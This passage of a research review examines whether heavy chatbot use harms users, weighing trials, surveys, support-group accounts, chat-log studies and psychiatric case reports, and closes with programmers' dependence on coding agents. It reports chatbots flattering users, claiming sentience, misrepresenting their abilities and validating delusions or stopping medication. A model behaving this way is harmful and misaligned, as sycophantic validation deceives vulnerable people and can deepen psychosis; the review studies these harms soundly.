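The p-value for the dependence interaction is probably too low. The trial had 981 final scores for each outcome, but the main regression table gives 4,896 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of data points treated as independent. That figure fits five rows of data per person (981 × 5 = 4,905, minus nine estimated coefficients), and the margins of error are about as narrow as 4,905 separate people would give. If the analysis counted each person's final score five times, the correct p-value would be around 0.2, which is not good evidence of a difference. The p-value for the socializing interaction would rise to about 0.15. The basic links between daily time and the four outcomes would survive the same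 correction. They also appear in a separate model that Fang and colleagues built for repeated surveys of the same people.

The study also randomly assigned only the topic, and participants chose how long to talk. Someone who discusses gardening for 20 minutes may differ in many ways from someone who leaves after five, and may already have grown fond of the chatbot. Participants could also change the subject after the opening prompt, so some of the longest non-personal conversations may have become personal.

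Programmers use AI far more than these participants did, and for different things. The average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool, which is about six times as long each day as the trial's heaviest user spent with ChatGPT. None of the 28 non-personal prompts involved programming. They included requests for a recipe, for ways to reduce screen time, and for help deciding whether to confront a noisy neighbor, though many people would call that last one personal.

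The questionnaires would also fit programmers badly. One of the five statements about emotional dependence is "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." A programmer who needs it only for work might agree. The socializing questions cover relatives and friends but not colleagues, so they might not show that she had stopped asking the person at the next desk for help.

Another result about non-personal conversation is more reliable, because the researchers assigned the topics at random and the comparison does not depend on how long people chose to chat. Among people who already scored 2 for problematic use after the first week, those given non-personal prompts finished about 0.23 points higher than similar people who had open-ended conversations. At the average starting score of 1.2, the topic made almost no difference. Probably few people scored as high as 2, so a handful of them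 could have produced this pattern. But it gives some reason to doubt that sticking to practical topics protects people who already struggle to control their use.

### What happens when researchers choose heavy users by voice

Alongside the trial, Phang and colleagues studied ordinary ChatGPT use. They ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues, such as affection, requests for support or pet names. They compared heavy voice users, drawn from each day's top 1,000, with a random sample of voice users.

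Every cue was more common among the heavy voice users, and some were more than twice as common. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, the majority showed most cues in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never, while a few people showed them in more than half. Over the months of the study, rates stayed level or fell for most people but rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT's behavior or events in people's lives caused the increases.

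The accompanying survey found smaller differences. It received 1,743 replies from heavy voice users and 2,333 from the comparison group. Heavy voice users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority in each group considered it a friend. The survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, but the voice feature started out on phones, so the survey may have missed many of the heaviest voice users.

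Choosing heavy users by voice may seriously skew the sample toward people who want emotional conversation. In the researchers' separate sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to type or talk, voice users did not clearly show more emotional cues, and Fang and colleagues found the highest levels in typed conversations. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

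A group of heavy voice users will therefore contain many people who came to ChatGPT for company. In this part of the study, the researchers ran the classifiers only on spoken conversations, so even if a programmer did qualify, her typed ones would be left out. Heavy voice users show more signs of emotional use than lighter voice users, but we can't assume the same of people who type all day. Researchers could find out by ranking accounts on total use, typed and spoken, and running the same classifiers on all their conversations.

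### People with few social ties

A widower who talks to an assistant for hours each evening may be at more risk than a programmer who uses one even more. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* describes how Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and their colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users about why they used the chatbots, how intensely they used them, how much they disclosed, and how many friends and relatives they could talk to about personal matters.

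More intense use at first appeared to go with higher well-being. But among people with small social networks, it went with lower well-being, most strongly for those who mainly wanted companionship. People more willing to disclose sensitive matters also tended to have lower well-being. Intense users who took pride in their use or found it meaningful, however, did well.

"Intense" use in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* is rather different from "heavy" use. According to the paper's supplement, the intensity score averages seven questions, only one of which asks about time per day. Others ask how many chatbots a person feels able to confide in, whether chatbots are part of their daily routine and whether they would be sorry to lose them. Someone who spends 20 minutes a day with a chatbot they would be sorry to lose could score higher than someone who spends three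 hours a day with one they don't care about. The study is therefore better evidence about attachment among isolated people than about hours of use.

It also shows that asking people their main reason for using a chatbot misses many who use it for company. Fewer than 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason, but about half described the chatbot in words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Some participants donated their chat sessions, and more than 80% of those sessions focused on emotional and social support. That figure is probably too high for Character.AI users in general, because donors disclosed more to chatbots and had lower well-being than people who kept their chats private.

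According to Stanford's summary, people with limited social networks felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots, but the survey cannot establish that order of events. Someone who has just lost a partner, for example, may have few people to confide in, low well-being and a new habit of talking to a chatbot at night, all because of the loss rather than the chatbot.

Signs of dependence in a conversation also do not always come with visible harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) read 114 conversation histories from 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after excluding those that were only role-play. They looked for signs of emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's independence. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of the histories and observable harm in 10.5%. Only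 9.8% of the users' messages contained any of these signs, so a grader who read single messages would see little to worry about in most of them. The true rate of harm could be higher, because harm outside the chat would often leave no trace in these histories.

In the trial, people who started with less social contact used ChatGPT slightly more, but the correlation was only −0.09, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Lonelier participants also had more emotional conversations. Isolation seems to have affected how people talked to ChatGPT more than how long they used it, at least when the researchers were paying them to use it every day.

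### Depression, work and personal use

Most programmers use AI for work, so it matters whether the links between AI use and poor mental health hold for work use or only for personal use. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a survey of 20,847 adults in April and May 2025. Of these adults, 10.3% used AI at least once a day. The survey measured depression with a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

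Among people who used AI at least daily, 32.0% scored 10 or more for depression, a common threshold for referring someone for treatment, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjusting for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity and place of residence, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than never-users. These two differences are too close to rank with confidence, but if each additional use made people more depressed, we would expect the larger difference among those who used AI several times a day.

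Respondents could report using AI for personal purposes, work, school or any combination of these. Personal use was associated with significantly more depressive symptoms, by 0.31 points, but use for work or school was not.

This is mildly reassuring for programmers, but the researchers recorded only whether people used AI for work at all. An accountant who drafts one letter a month with it and a programmer who runs an agent all day would give the same answer. Many people also used AI for both work and personal purposes, since 87.1% of daily users used it for personal purposes and 48.0% for work. The researchers did not report a direct comparison of work and personal use, so the lack of a significant link for work doesn't prove that the two differ.

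For *Beyond Frequency* (October 2026), Cao, Zhai and Zheng surveyed 3,283 university students, mostly in Guangxi, China. How often students used AI for study or work had no significant link with depressive symptoms. But the 17.4% who used it for programming or debugging had slightly more symptoms than other students, with a standardized coefficient of 0.057. The coefficient was similar for writing assistance (0.060) and a little lower for chat or companionship (0.039). Students who used AI to look up information had fewer symptoms (−0.089).

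The link with programming remained after Cao and colleagues adjusted for students' confidence with AI, their understanding of it and their anxiety when they couldn't use it, while the link with companionship faded. The coefficient of 0.057 for programming is tiny, though, and students who need help debugging may feel worse because they are struggling with a hard course. Students also reported only whether they had ever used AI for programming, so the survey does not show whether those who used it for longer felt worse. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that technical use is harmless just because the American survey found no link for work.

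Anxiety at being without AI had a much stronger link with depressive symptoms (0.235). Students who used AI more frequently reported more of this anxiety, but they also felt more competent with AI, and students who felt competent had fewer symptoms. These opposing links may explain why frequency on its own did not predict symptoms. A heavy user who checks the output and can manage without the tool may face very different risks from one who panics when it goes down.

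### Following people over time

The American team also studied what happened to people later, in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), using three rounds of survey data from June 2024 to January 2025. In an emulated trial, researchers analyze survey data as though people had been randomly assigned to their groups. They give some people's answers more weight than others so that the groups are similar in everything measured at the start, and then compare the groups at a later date.

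High-frequency use here meant several times a week or more, a much lower threshold than daily use. At follow-up, high-frequency users scored 0.18 points lower for depression than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.94 points lower to 0.59 points higher. If the method's assumptions hold, an average increase as large as the 1.08 points in the team's other survey is unlikely, at least for people who use AI this often.

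Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the emulated trial's first survey (16.3%) took part in the follow-up. If people who became depressed were less likely to return, the analysis could have missed a real effect. Any harm that had built up before the first survey would also be hard to see in later changes. The average for people who use AI a few times a week is weak evidence about those who use it for hours every day.

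HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression* reports that the team now thinks links in earlier one-time surveys may have come from confounding, meaning differences between users and non-users that have nothing to do with AI. The team also says it cannot rule out substantial effects in a very small group. I would put more weight on this follow-up than on the one-time survey when judging whether AI makes the average user depressed. The follow-up did not measure emotional dependence, so it provides no evidence about that risk.

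### Separating cause from selection

Heavy users may be lonelier because time with a chatbot replaces time with friends. The causation may also be reversed, with lonely people seeking out chatbots. Or a third factor may drive both loneliness and heavy use. Losing a job, for example, can cut someone off from colleagues and leave whole days free for ChatGPT. All of these could be true at once, even for the same person.

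*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, a one-time survey of 952 people, found more distress among very frequent users of generative AI. On a questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis, the 113 people who used it several times a day or more had an average distress score of 21.75, compared with 12.71 for less frequent users. People who had ever used generative AI and people who never had reported similar levels of distress, averaging 13.90 and 13.05. Distress could lead to frequent use, or frequent use could add to distress, and we can't tell which from this survey.

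The MIT and OpenAI trial deals with part of this problem because it measured people at the start. Initial isolation does not explain why people who used ChatGPT for longer lost social contact during the month. People who began with few contacts tended to gain some, probably because unusually low scores tend to move back toward the average. But the trial could not rule out the effects of changes in people's lives during the month. If a participant's relationship ended in the second week, she might have talked to ChatGPT for longer and also finished the month lonelier, and the analysis would have linked her loneliness to her extra minutes.

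To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to change one thing at a time. They could randomly assign how many hours people use a chatbot. In another experiment, they could offer lonely users more human company, such as a weekly club, and see whether their chatbot use falls.

| Explanation | If chance decides the hours | If lonely users gain human company |
|---|---|---|
| Use causes loneliness | People with more hours become lonelier | Loneliness falls, but hours need not |
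| Lonely people use more | Loneliness does not depend on hours | Hours fall as loneliness falls |
| A third factor drives both | Loneliness does not depend on hours | Hours stay much the same |

Researchers could ask existing heavy users to cut down, since they can't reasonably assign people to spend eight hours a day with a companion chatbot. Perlis and colleagues point to trials in which giving up social media for a short time produced very modest improvements in mood. But a programmer who gives up her coding agent for a month may feel worse simply because she misses her deadlines, so her employer would also have to reduce her workload.

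A company that plans to give all its teams a coding agent could randomize the order in which they receive it. The teams still waiting would serve as the comparison group that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. Researchers would survey everyone beforehand and at regular intervals, and record working hours, sleep, and contact with colleagues and friends. The surveys would need separate questions about emotional and functional dependence. To test whether the purpose of use matters as well as the amount, the researchers could run a second trial among people who use an assistant mainly for conversation, and compare the effect of an extra hour of use in the two trials.

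Such trials would have to be large. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, final emotional dependence scores had a standard deviation of about 0.57 after the analysis adjusted for starting scores and the other factors. If a new trial had a similar spread, researchers would need about 500 people in each of two groups to detect a difference of 0.1 points by the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm). To detect a 0.1-point difference between technical and non-technical users in the effect of extra hours, they would need four groups of about 1,000 people each.

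Even then, averages could hide severe harm to a few people. If one heavy user in 200 became seriously dependent, a group of 500 heavy users would include only two or three such people, and their scores would barely change the average. Researchers who want to understand what happened to these people have to start from individual cases.

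## Reading reports of severe harm

Most of what researchers know about severe harm comes from people who reported it afterwards, their families and hospital notes. Researchers can learn from an individual account how a false belief grew, what the chatbot replied and what the person lost, but not how common such cases are or whether heavy technical users run a higher risk. To estimate either, they have to know how the cases came to light and how common the same kind of use is among people who weren't harmed.

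### 185 accounts from a support group

The Human Line Project is a support group for people who believe that a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. Between August 2025 and February 2026 it gathered accounts through an online form, and Morrin and colleagues analyzed them. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners and friends. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third rater settled disagreements. Nobody could check the events or the diagnoses. The group's chief executive, Etienne Brisson, is one of the paper's authors.

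The raters found isolation in 56.8% of the accounts, a hospital admission in 21.1% and a lost job in 16.8%. Four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide.

Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, at 20.0%, followed by creativity or leisure (19.5%) and emotional support (18.4%). Work or education came to 16.2% and research to 6.5%. An account could fall under more than one reason. None of these categories isolates technical use, because "work or education" would include sales emails and school essays as well as programming.

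Forty-two accounts (22.7%) met the researchers' eight-hour threshold for intensive use. The raters found clear signs of delusions (fixed beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence) in 102 accounts. Of these, 16 involved a supposed scientific discovery and 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. Someone who believes he has made a scientific discovery may never have used the chatbot for scientific work before.

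First-hand and second-hand accounts differed so much that the combined percentages can mislead.

| Found in the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Intensive use | 14.7% | 31.1% |
| Use for companionship | 31.6% | 7.8% |
| Use for work or education | 25.3% | 6.7% |
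| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

People who lose insight can't recognize that something is wrong with their thinking, so they are unlikely to report it themselves. Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may write in about more severe or more visible cases. The form also accounts for some of the gaps, because Human Line asked relatives directly whether the person had become isolated, but not about reasons for use, hours of use or earlier diagnoses. A mother who left out that her son used the chatbot for programming may not have thought it mattered. The first-hand column is therefore the better guide to what people used chatbots for.

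How the group found people also affects who is in the sample. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Brisson describes searching Reddit for stories like that of his relative, who had spent three weeks in a hospital after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. In the first week he messaged about 25 people and got around 10 replies, six of which involved a death or a hospitalization. Another member, James, joined after recognizing his own experience in a newspaper article about a man's delusional spiral. People whose troubles resemble a published story are more likely to find the group than a programmer who can no longer write code unaided, who would have little reason to contact it.

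### The chat logs of 19 people

Chat logs preserve what both sides wrote, whereas personal accounts depend on memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The Logic cites Brisson as saying that Human Line referred 12 of the 19. The log study and the 185 accounts are therefore not independent, and some people may be in both.

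After reading the logs, the researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as express romantic interest. They had a language model apply the codes to all 391,562 messages, then checked 560 of its labels against their own. Among the 280 randomly chosen labels, the model found the code present 49 times, but most human raters agreed that it was present only 25 times. Many of the published rates are therefore probably too high.

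More than 80% of all chatbot messages showed some marker of sycophancy, and the average across participants was more than 70%. The choice of average matters because one participant's logs contain 31% of all the messages. The markers include restating what the user just said, which appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages and is common in harmless conversations. Without logs from unharmed users, we can't tell how unusual the 80% is.

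More worryingly, 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. One chatbot described a user's idea as "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

The researchers also looked at how long conversations continued after each kind of message. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, misrepresented its abilities or attributed grand significance to the user. The result for abilities is weak evidence, because the model and the human raters agreed on which messages belonged in that category barely more often than chance. The other results are correlations. Flattery may keep people talking, but people who talk for hours may also be more likely to get onto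 romance or grand significance. For technical users, the link with grand significance matters most, because a chatbot can praise an invention extravagantly without any romance.

Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories. One user discussed physics with a chatbot, which explained some of it wrongly. The user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another was brainstorming inventions, and the chatbot encouraged ideas such as hair that works as an antenna for consciousness. A third became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, while the chatbot compared them to geniuses. Other theories came from conversations about mental health or requests for mind-blowing insights into reality.

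None of the 19 summaries describes someone who started with ordinary programming or engineering. The summaries are only a few sentences long and don't list occupations, so one of the 19 people may still be a programmer. Several people with no scientific theory also started with practical or creative tasks. One was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot was playing. Another asked for career advice and later began planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters.

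### People who began with practical questions

The man in the article James read was Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto. For a couple of years he had asked ChatGPT everyday questions, such as whether his dog would die after eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025 he asked it about pi. The conversation turned to the nature of mathematics, and soon ChatGPT told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When Brooks objected that he hadn't graduated from high school, ChatGPT replied that this gave him a unique perspective.

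Brooks came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption and had made ChatGPT sentient, and he contacted government authorities in the United States and Canada to warn them. When nobody responded, he began to doubt his claims. He put them to Google's Gemini and eventually got the answer that they were impossible. He had suicidal thoughts afterwards and is now in therapy. Brooks told Michigan Public that he had no earlier mental health problems. He is suing OpenAI, so a court may test the accuracy of his account.

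By the definitions used here, Brooks was a casual user until that May. A study that sorted people by their use in the previous month would have grouped him with the retired teacher. His later use was mathematical, but he didn't have the training to check a proof and, it seems, had no one who could check it for him.

*AI Psychosis* (2026), a Pulitzer Center investigation for The Observer, describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker in the west of England who started using xAI's chatbot Grok to find ways of earning money from home. He asked about building a website and within days was talking to Grok for hours at a time. The conversations soon included God, quantum mechanics and what would happen to Einstein's equations if language replaced space. Jim stopped sleeping and became manic, and in April 2025 the authorities detained him in a psychiatric facility. His doctors now believe extended chatbot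 use caused the episode. He had diagnoses of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and post-traumatic stress disorder and a history of drug use, but had never been psychotic or manic before.

Some of those affected do work in technology. An Amsterdam IT consultant named Biesma tried ChatGPT out of curiosity after ending a contract early. Within months he had put €100,000 into a startup based on a delusion, been hospitalized three times and tried to kill himself. According to The Guardian's account, quoted in OSNews' *Will AI chatbots be the tobacco of the future*, he was nearly 50, his daughter had left home and remote work had made him feel "a little isolated". He smoked some cannabis and had never had a mental illness. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions Anthony Tan, a 26-year-old software developer who spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward after becoming convinced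 that he was living in a simulation, and a New York accountant with the same belief.

These cases show that people who work in technology can develop delusions too, but not that technical use led to the delusions. In Biesma's case, the end of a contract and the empty hours that followed look at least as important.

### People who began with personal needs

Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe a 29-year-old mother of two, whom they call Allyson, with no psychiatric history. In March 2025 she asked ChatGPT for marriage advice, a first question no stranger than Brooks's about pi. She went on to ask whether it could reach other planes of reality, and came to believe in interdimensional "guardians".

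*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot from the previous three months on her phone. The chatbot had told her, without any basis, that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time her parents took her to the hospital, she was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. But she had also had a cold and total insomnia for a week and had a slight fever, so the chatbot was only one of several possible causes.

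In some cases, the illness clearly began before the heavy AI use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a history of social anxiety who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, and prescribed medication. Over the following weeks, he came to spend most evenings alone with an AI. This use could not have started the psychosis, but it may have made it harder to treat.

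*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient, Ms. A, whose technical knowledge did not protect her. She was a 26-year-old medical professional who had worked with language models and understood them well, though she had never used a chatbot. She first tried ChatGPT after 36 hours on call without enough sleep. Some of her questions were mundane, but she also wanted to find out whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him, but also told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging and that she was not crazy. After a second sleepless night, she was in a psychiatric hospital within hours.

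Ms. A had earlier diagnoses of depression, anxiety and ADHD, and was taking a prescription stimulant. She recovered on antipsychotic medication. Three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she lost sleep while traveling and became delusional again. Pierre and colleagues note that this second episode arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which suggests that the chatbot's role may have been more coincidental than causal. For the first episode, though, they were convinced from the logs that ChatGPT had helped the delusion to form.

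It is not always clear whether someone's use began as practical or personal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Micky Small used ChatGPT to outline screenplays during her master's degree. In spring 2025, while she was doing her regular writing, it told her it had been with her through many lifetimes. At first she thought this was crazy. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, she recalls going to a beach for a sunset date with another writer, who never came.

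Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues see a common pattern in such cases. Users start with practical queries, come to trust the chatbot and then move on to personal or philosophical subjects. The pattern fits Brooks, Jim and Small, but most people start with practical queries, and the vast majority come to no harm. A tester could learn more from the change of subject than from the first question.

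### Hospital records and earlier illness

Hospitals see people who would never contact a support group, and clinicians examine them in person. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covers the notes of 215,712 behavioral health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers searched the records of patients diagnosed with psychosis for AI-related keywords, then read the notes. In 28 patients, chatbot use had made psychotic symptoms worse. Another 17 had used AI neutrally, such as to look up recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

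Seventeen of the 28 patients whose symptoms had worsened (61%) were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of the neutral group and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues conclude that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Their comparison is useful because all three groups came from the same hospital records. But clinicians may ask more about recent events during a first episode, and so record more chatbot use.

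People with a first episode of psychosis may already have had other mental health problems. Of the 28 patients, 24 had already had outpatient treatment, 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who fits this second pattern. Drugs had set off his mania, and a chatbot then appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice.

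The evidence that most affected people had no prior illness is weak. Raters of the Human Line accounts suspected that a mental illness was appearing for the first time in 44.9% of cases, but this was among the items they agreed on least. Across all accounts, 32.4% recorded an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but that figure is too low because nobody asked the relatives about earlier diagnoses. Among people who wrote about themselves, 54.7% reported an earlier diagnosis, though only 8.4% reported a history of psychotic disorder.

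A truthful statement that someone had never been ill may still leave out a lot. Pierre and colleagues list factors that only a careful clinical history would reveal, including mild undiagnosed illness, lost sleep, recent trauma, cannabis or stimulant use, relatives with psychosis and a long-standing interest in the paranormal. Many people with several of these factors never become psychotic, so finding one after the fact doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) treats it as an open question whether chatbots can trigger psychosis in someone with no mental health history. It also notes that the published cases come mostly from English-speaking, high-income settings.

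Other clinical reports are even less useful for estimating risk. By August 2025, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, had seen a dozen people hospitalized after losing touch with reality, according to AHCJ's *Health Journalism Glossary*. He described them as isolated and said that AI can "supercharge vulnerabilities". In an American Psychological Association survey summarized by epocrates, 15% of psychologists whose patients used chatbots reported distorted thinking or delusions in those patients. A psychologist with just one affected patient counts toward that 15%, so the figure doesn't show what share of patients were affected. Only 6.3% of those invited completed the survey.

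Bergson and colleagues divide their 28 cases by all 215,712 patients to get a rate of 0.013%, which they remark is close to OpenAI's estimates. The similarity means little because their figure is the share of one hospital's mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI counted messages and weekly users. The hospital figure is also probably too low, because it leaves out patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots. The researchers did not sort patients by occupation or purpose of use, so there is no rate for technical users.

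### The April 2025 update

Eighty-six of the Human Line accounts give a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fall between April and September 2025. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it much more likely to agree with users. When a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, it replied "good for you". OpenAI withdrew the update within days and acknowledged that the model had been validating doubts and fueling anger.

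The timing suggests a link, but other things changed too. Morrin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT gained memory across conversations in the same month and that the number of users was growing. Human Line also opened its form that August, when events from the spring and summer were still recent.

The update can't explain several of the best-known cases. Allyson's conversations began in March, before OpenAI released it. Jim was using Grok, another company's product. Brooks asked about pi in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, though the version of GPT-4o that remained could still be very sycophantic. In the log study, GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats whose model the researchers could identify. They also found sycophancy and delusions in chats with its successor, GPT-5, but had too little data to compare the two.

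At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases (86%) came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That share is less striking given that this period covers about 57% of the months in the study and that far more people were using chatbots by then. Sycophancy probably contributed to some of these cases, but it is impossible to tell how many from the dates alone. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, so a rate based on reports from 2025 may not hold for current models.

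### The base-rate check

Psychiatrists often mention long hours when they describe these cases. In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, Pierre says that trouble in people without earlier problems typically arises when they use chatbots "for hours and hours on end". To judge whether heavy use is unusually common among harmed users, we need to know how common it is among all users. Dividing heavy users' share of the reports by their share of all users shows how over-represented they are.

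Intensive use appears in 22.7% of the Human Line reports. If 1% of all chatbot users were intensive users by the same definition, their share of the reports would be about 23 times their share of users. The other 99% of users would account for the remaining 77.3% of reports, so an intensive user would be about 29 times as likely as another user to appear in one.

The 1% is only an assumption to illustrate the method, and the answer depends heavily on it.

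| If intensive users make up this share of all users | They are over-represented in the reports by |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 227 times |
| 1% | 23 times |
| 5% | 4.5 times |
| 10% | 2.3 times |
| 22.7% | Not at all |

The 22.7% is also uncertain. The raters counted use as intensive only when an account clearly described it, so some of the remaining 143 accounts may also have come from intensive users. If half of them did, the share would rise to 61%, and intensive users would be over-represented by a factor of 61 at the assumed base rate. Similarly, raters found a chatbot challenging the user's beliefs in only three of the 185 accounts, but people who write about harm may leave out the chatbot's warnings. We know that ChatGPT warned Ms. A because her doctors read the logs.

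People who contact a support group also differ from harmed users as a whole. Relatives may be more likely to report someone who stays up all night with a chatbot than someone who uses one for half an hour a day and quietly believes what it says. If so, reports will over-represent intensive users even if their risk is no higher.

We also can't tell from the ratio whether long hours came before the harm. Jim had been using Grok for only a few months when he became ill, and someone who can't sleep or believes he has a secret mission will probably spend more time with the chatbot. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarizes a review of 36 media-reported cases in which harm began anywhere from less than 48 hours to months after the person started using a chatbot. High-intensity use was typical, but someone who becomes ill within two days hasn't had time to become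 a long-term heavy user. A fair comparison would measure hours of use before the first signs of trouble. The trial evidence on loneliness and dependence comes from following people from the start, but there were far too few of them to detect outcomes this rare.

There is no matched base rate for technical users, and their share of the reports is also unknown. "Work or education" is too broad a category, "research" could include looking up a holiday, and a delusion about physics does not show what the person was using the assistant for. Dividing the 6.5% for research by software's 40% share of conversations on Claude.ai cannot show that technical users are six times safer than average, because the first figure is a share of people and the second a share of conversations. The figures also cover different activities and mostly different products, since only 3.8% of the Human Line accounts involved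 Claude.

The figure for companionship has the same problem. Companionship appears in 20% of the accounts, and 16% of US adults in one national survey had used AI for it, which would give a ratio of 1.25. With the first-hand accounts alone, the ratio would be about 2. The survey's companionship question went to everyone, including people who never use chatbots, while the Human Line raters had to find companionship in what people chose to write. Neither ratio is a sound basis for ranking companionship against technical use.

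A company with access to accounts could do much better by matching each account with a confirmed delusional spiral to several unharmed accounts from the same country that were active in the same month on the same model. It could then compare what all these people used the assistant for, and for how many hours, in the weeks before the spiral began. Clinicians could add to this by asking every new patient, including those whose illness seems unrelated to AI, the same questions about hours of use, purpose, sleep and whether anyone else had checked the chatbot's claims.

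## Measuring over-trust, lost skill and overwork among programmers

To find out whether a programmer who has stopped checking her agent's code is at risk, researchers have to test how well she understands the code and what she can still do without AI, because she won't appear in a hospital's records of psychosis. They also have to compare her own view of AI's benefits with measurements, since she may feel that her work is going well.

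### Dependence, over-trust and addiction at work

Functional dependence shows during an outage, when the programmer turns to the documentation, searches the web and finishes later than planned. Over-trust is easier to spot while the agent is working. She might glance at a change to the payment system for ten seconds, as she would at a change to a button's color, even though a mistake in the payment system could do far more damage. The clearest sign of addiction is a repeated failure to stop, so one late night before a deadline would not be enough. She might decide to finish at seven, keep starting agent tasks until midnight, and do the same the following week although she is exhausted and her manager has complained.

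de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, looked for these patterns among 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. They asked people to imagine arriving at work to find their AI tools unavailable. Forty-five expected to work more slowly or with more effort, and 35 expected little or no effect. Nineteen gave answers that the researchers read as over-reliance, such as waiting for the tool to come back or asking colleagues only when it was down. Very few mentioned feelings, though some said the work would be tedious or draining. The researchers concluded that most people's dependence was functional, with some over-reliance and little sign of addiction.

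The multiple-choice answers are less reassuring. On most of the ten questions about addiction-related behavior, more than half of the respondents chose "often" or "very often". Many said they often felt restless without AI, or had planned to rely on it less and failed. De Souza Santos and colleagues give these answers less weight because people rarely described a loss of control in their own words. But the written question was about the effect of an outage on daily tasks, which invites answers about speed rather than about attempts to cut down.

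The multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate the problem. Spending longer with an AI tool than intended could just mean that a bug was hard to fix. On every frequency question, a more frequent answer counted as a worse problem, so someone who tends to tick "often" would score high throughout. A clear majority reported often ignoring coworkers or meetings and trusting AI to complete their work, which is surprising enough to raise doubts about how people understood the questions.

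Neither set of answers can show how common these patterns are among programmers. The researchers wanted a wide range of experiences, so they recruited AI users through a paid research website and mailing lists rather than drawing a random sample, and they could not calculate a response rate. Counts from the written answers also include only what people happened to mention. Forty-five out of 119 is 38%, but the other 62% would not necessarily work just as fast without AI. To estimate prevalence, researchers would need a random sample of a defined group and a questionnaire checked against clinical interviews or records of use.

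### Learning with and without AI

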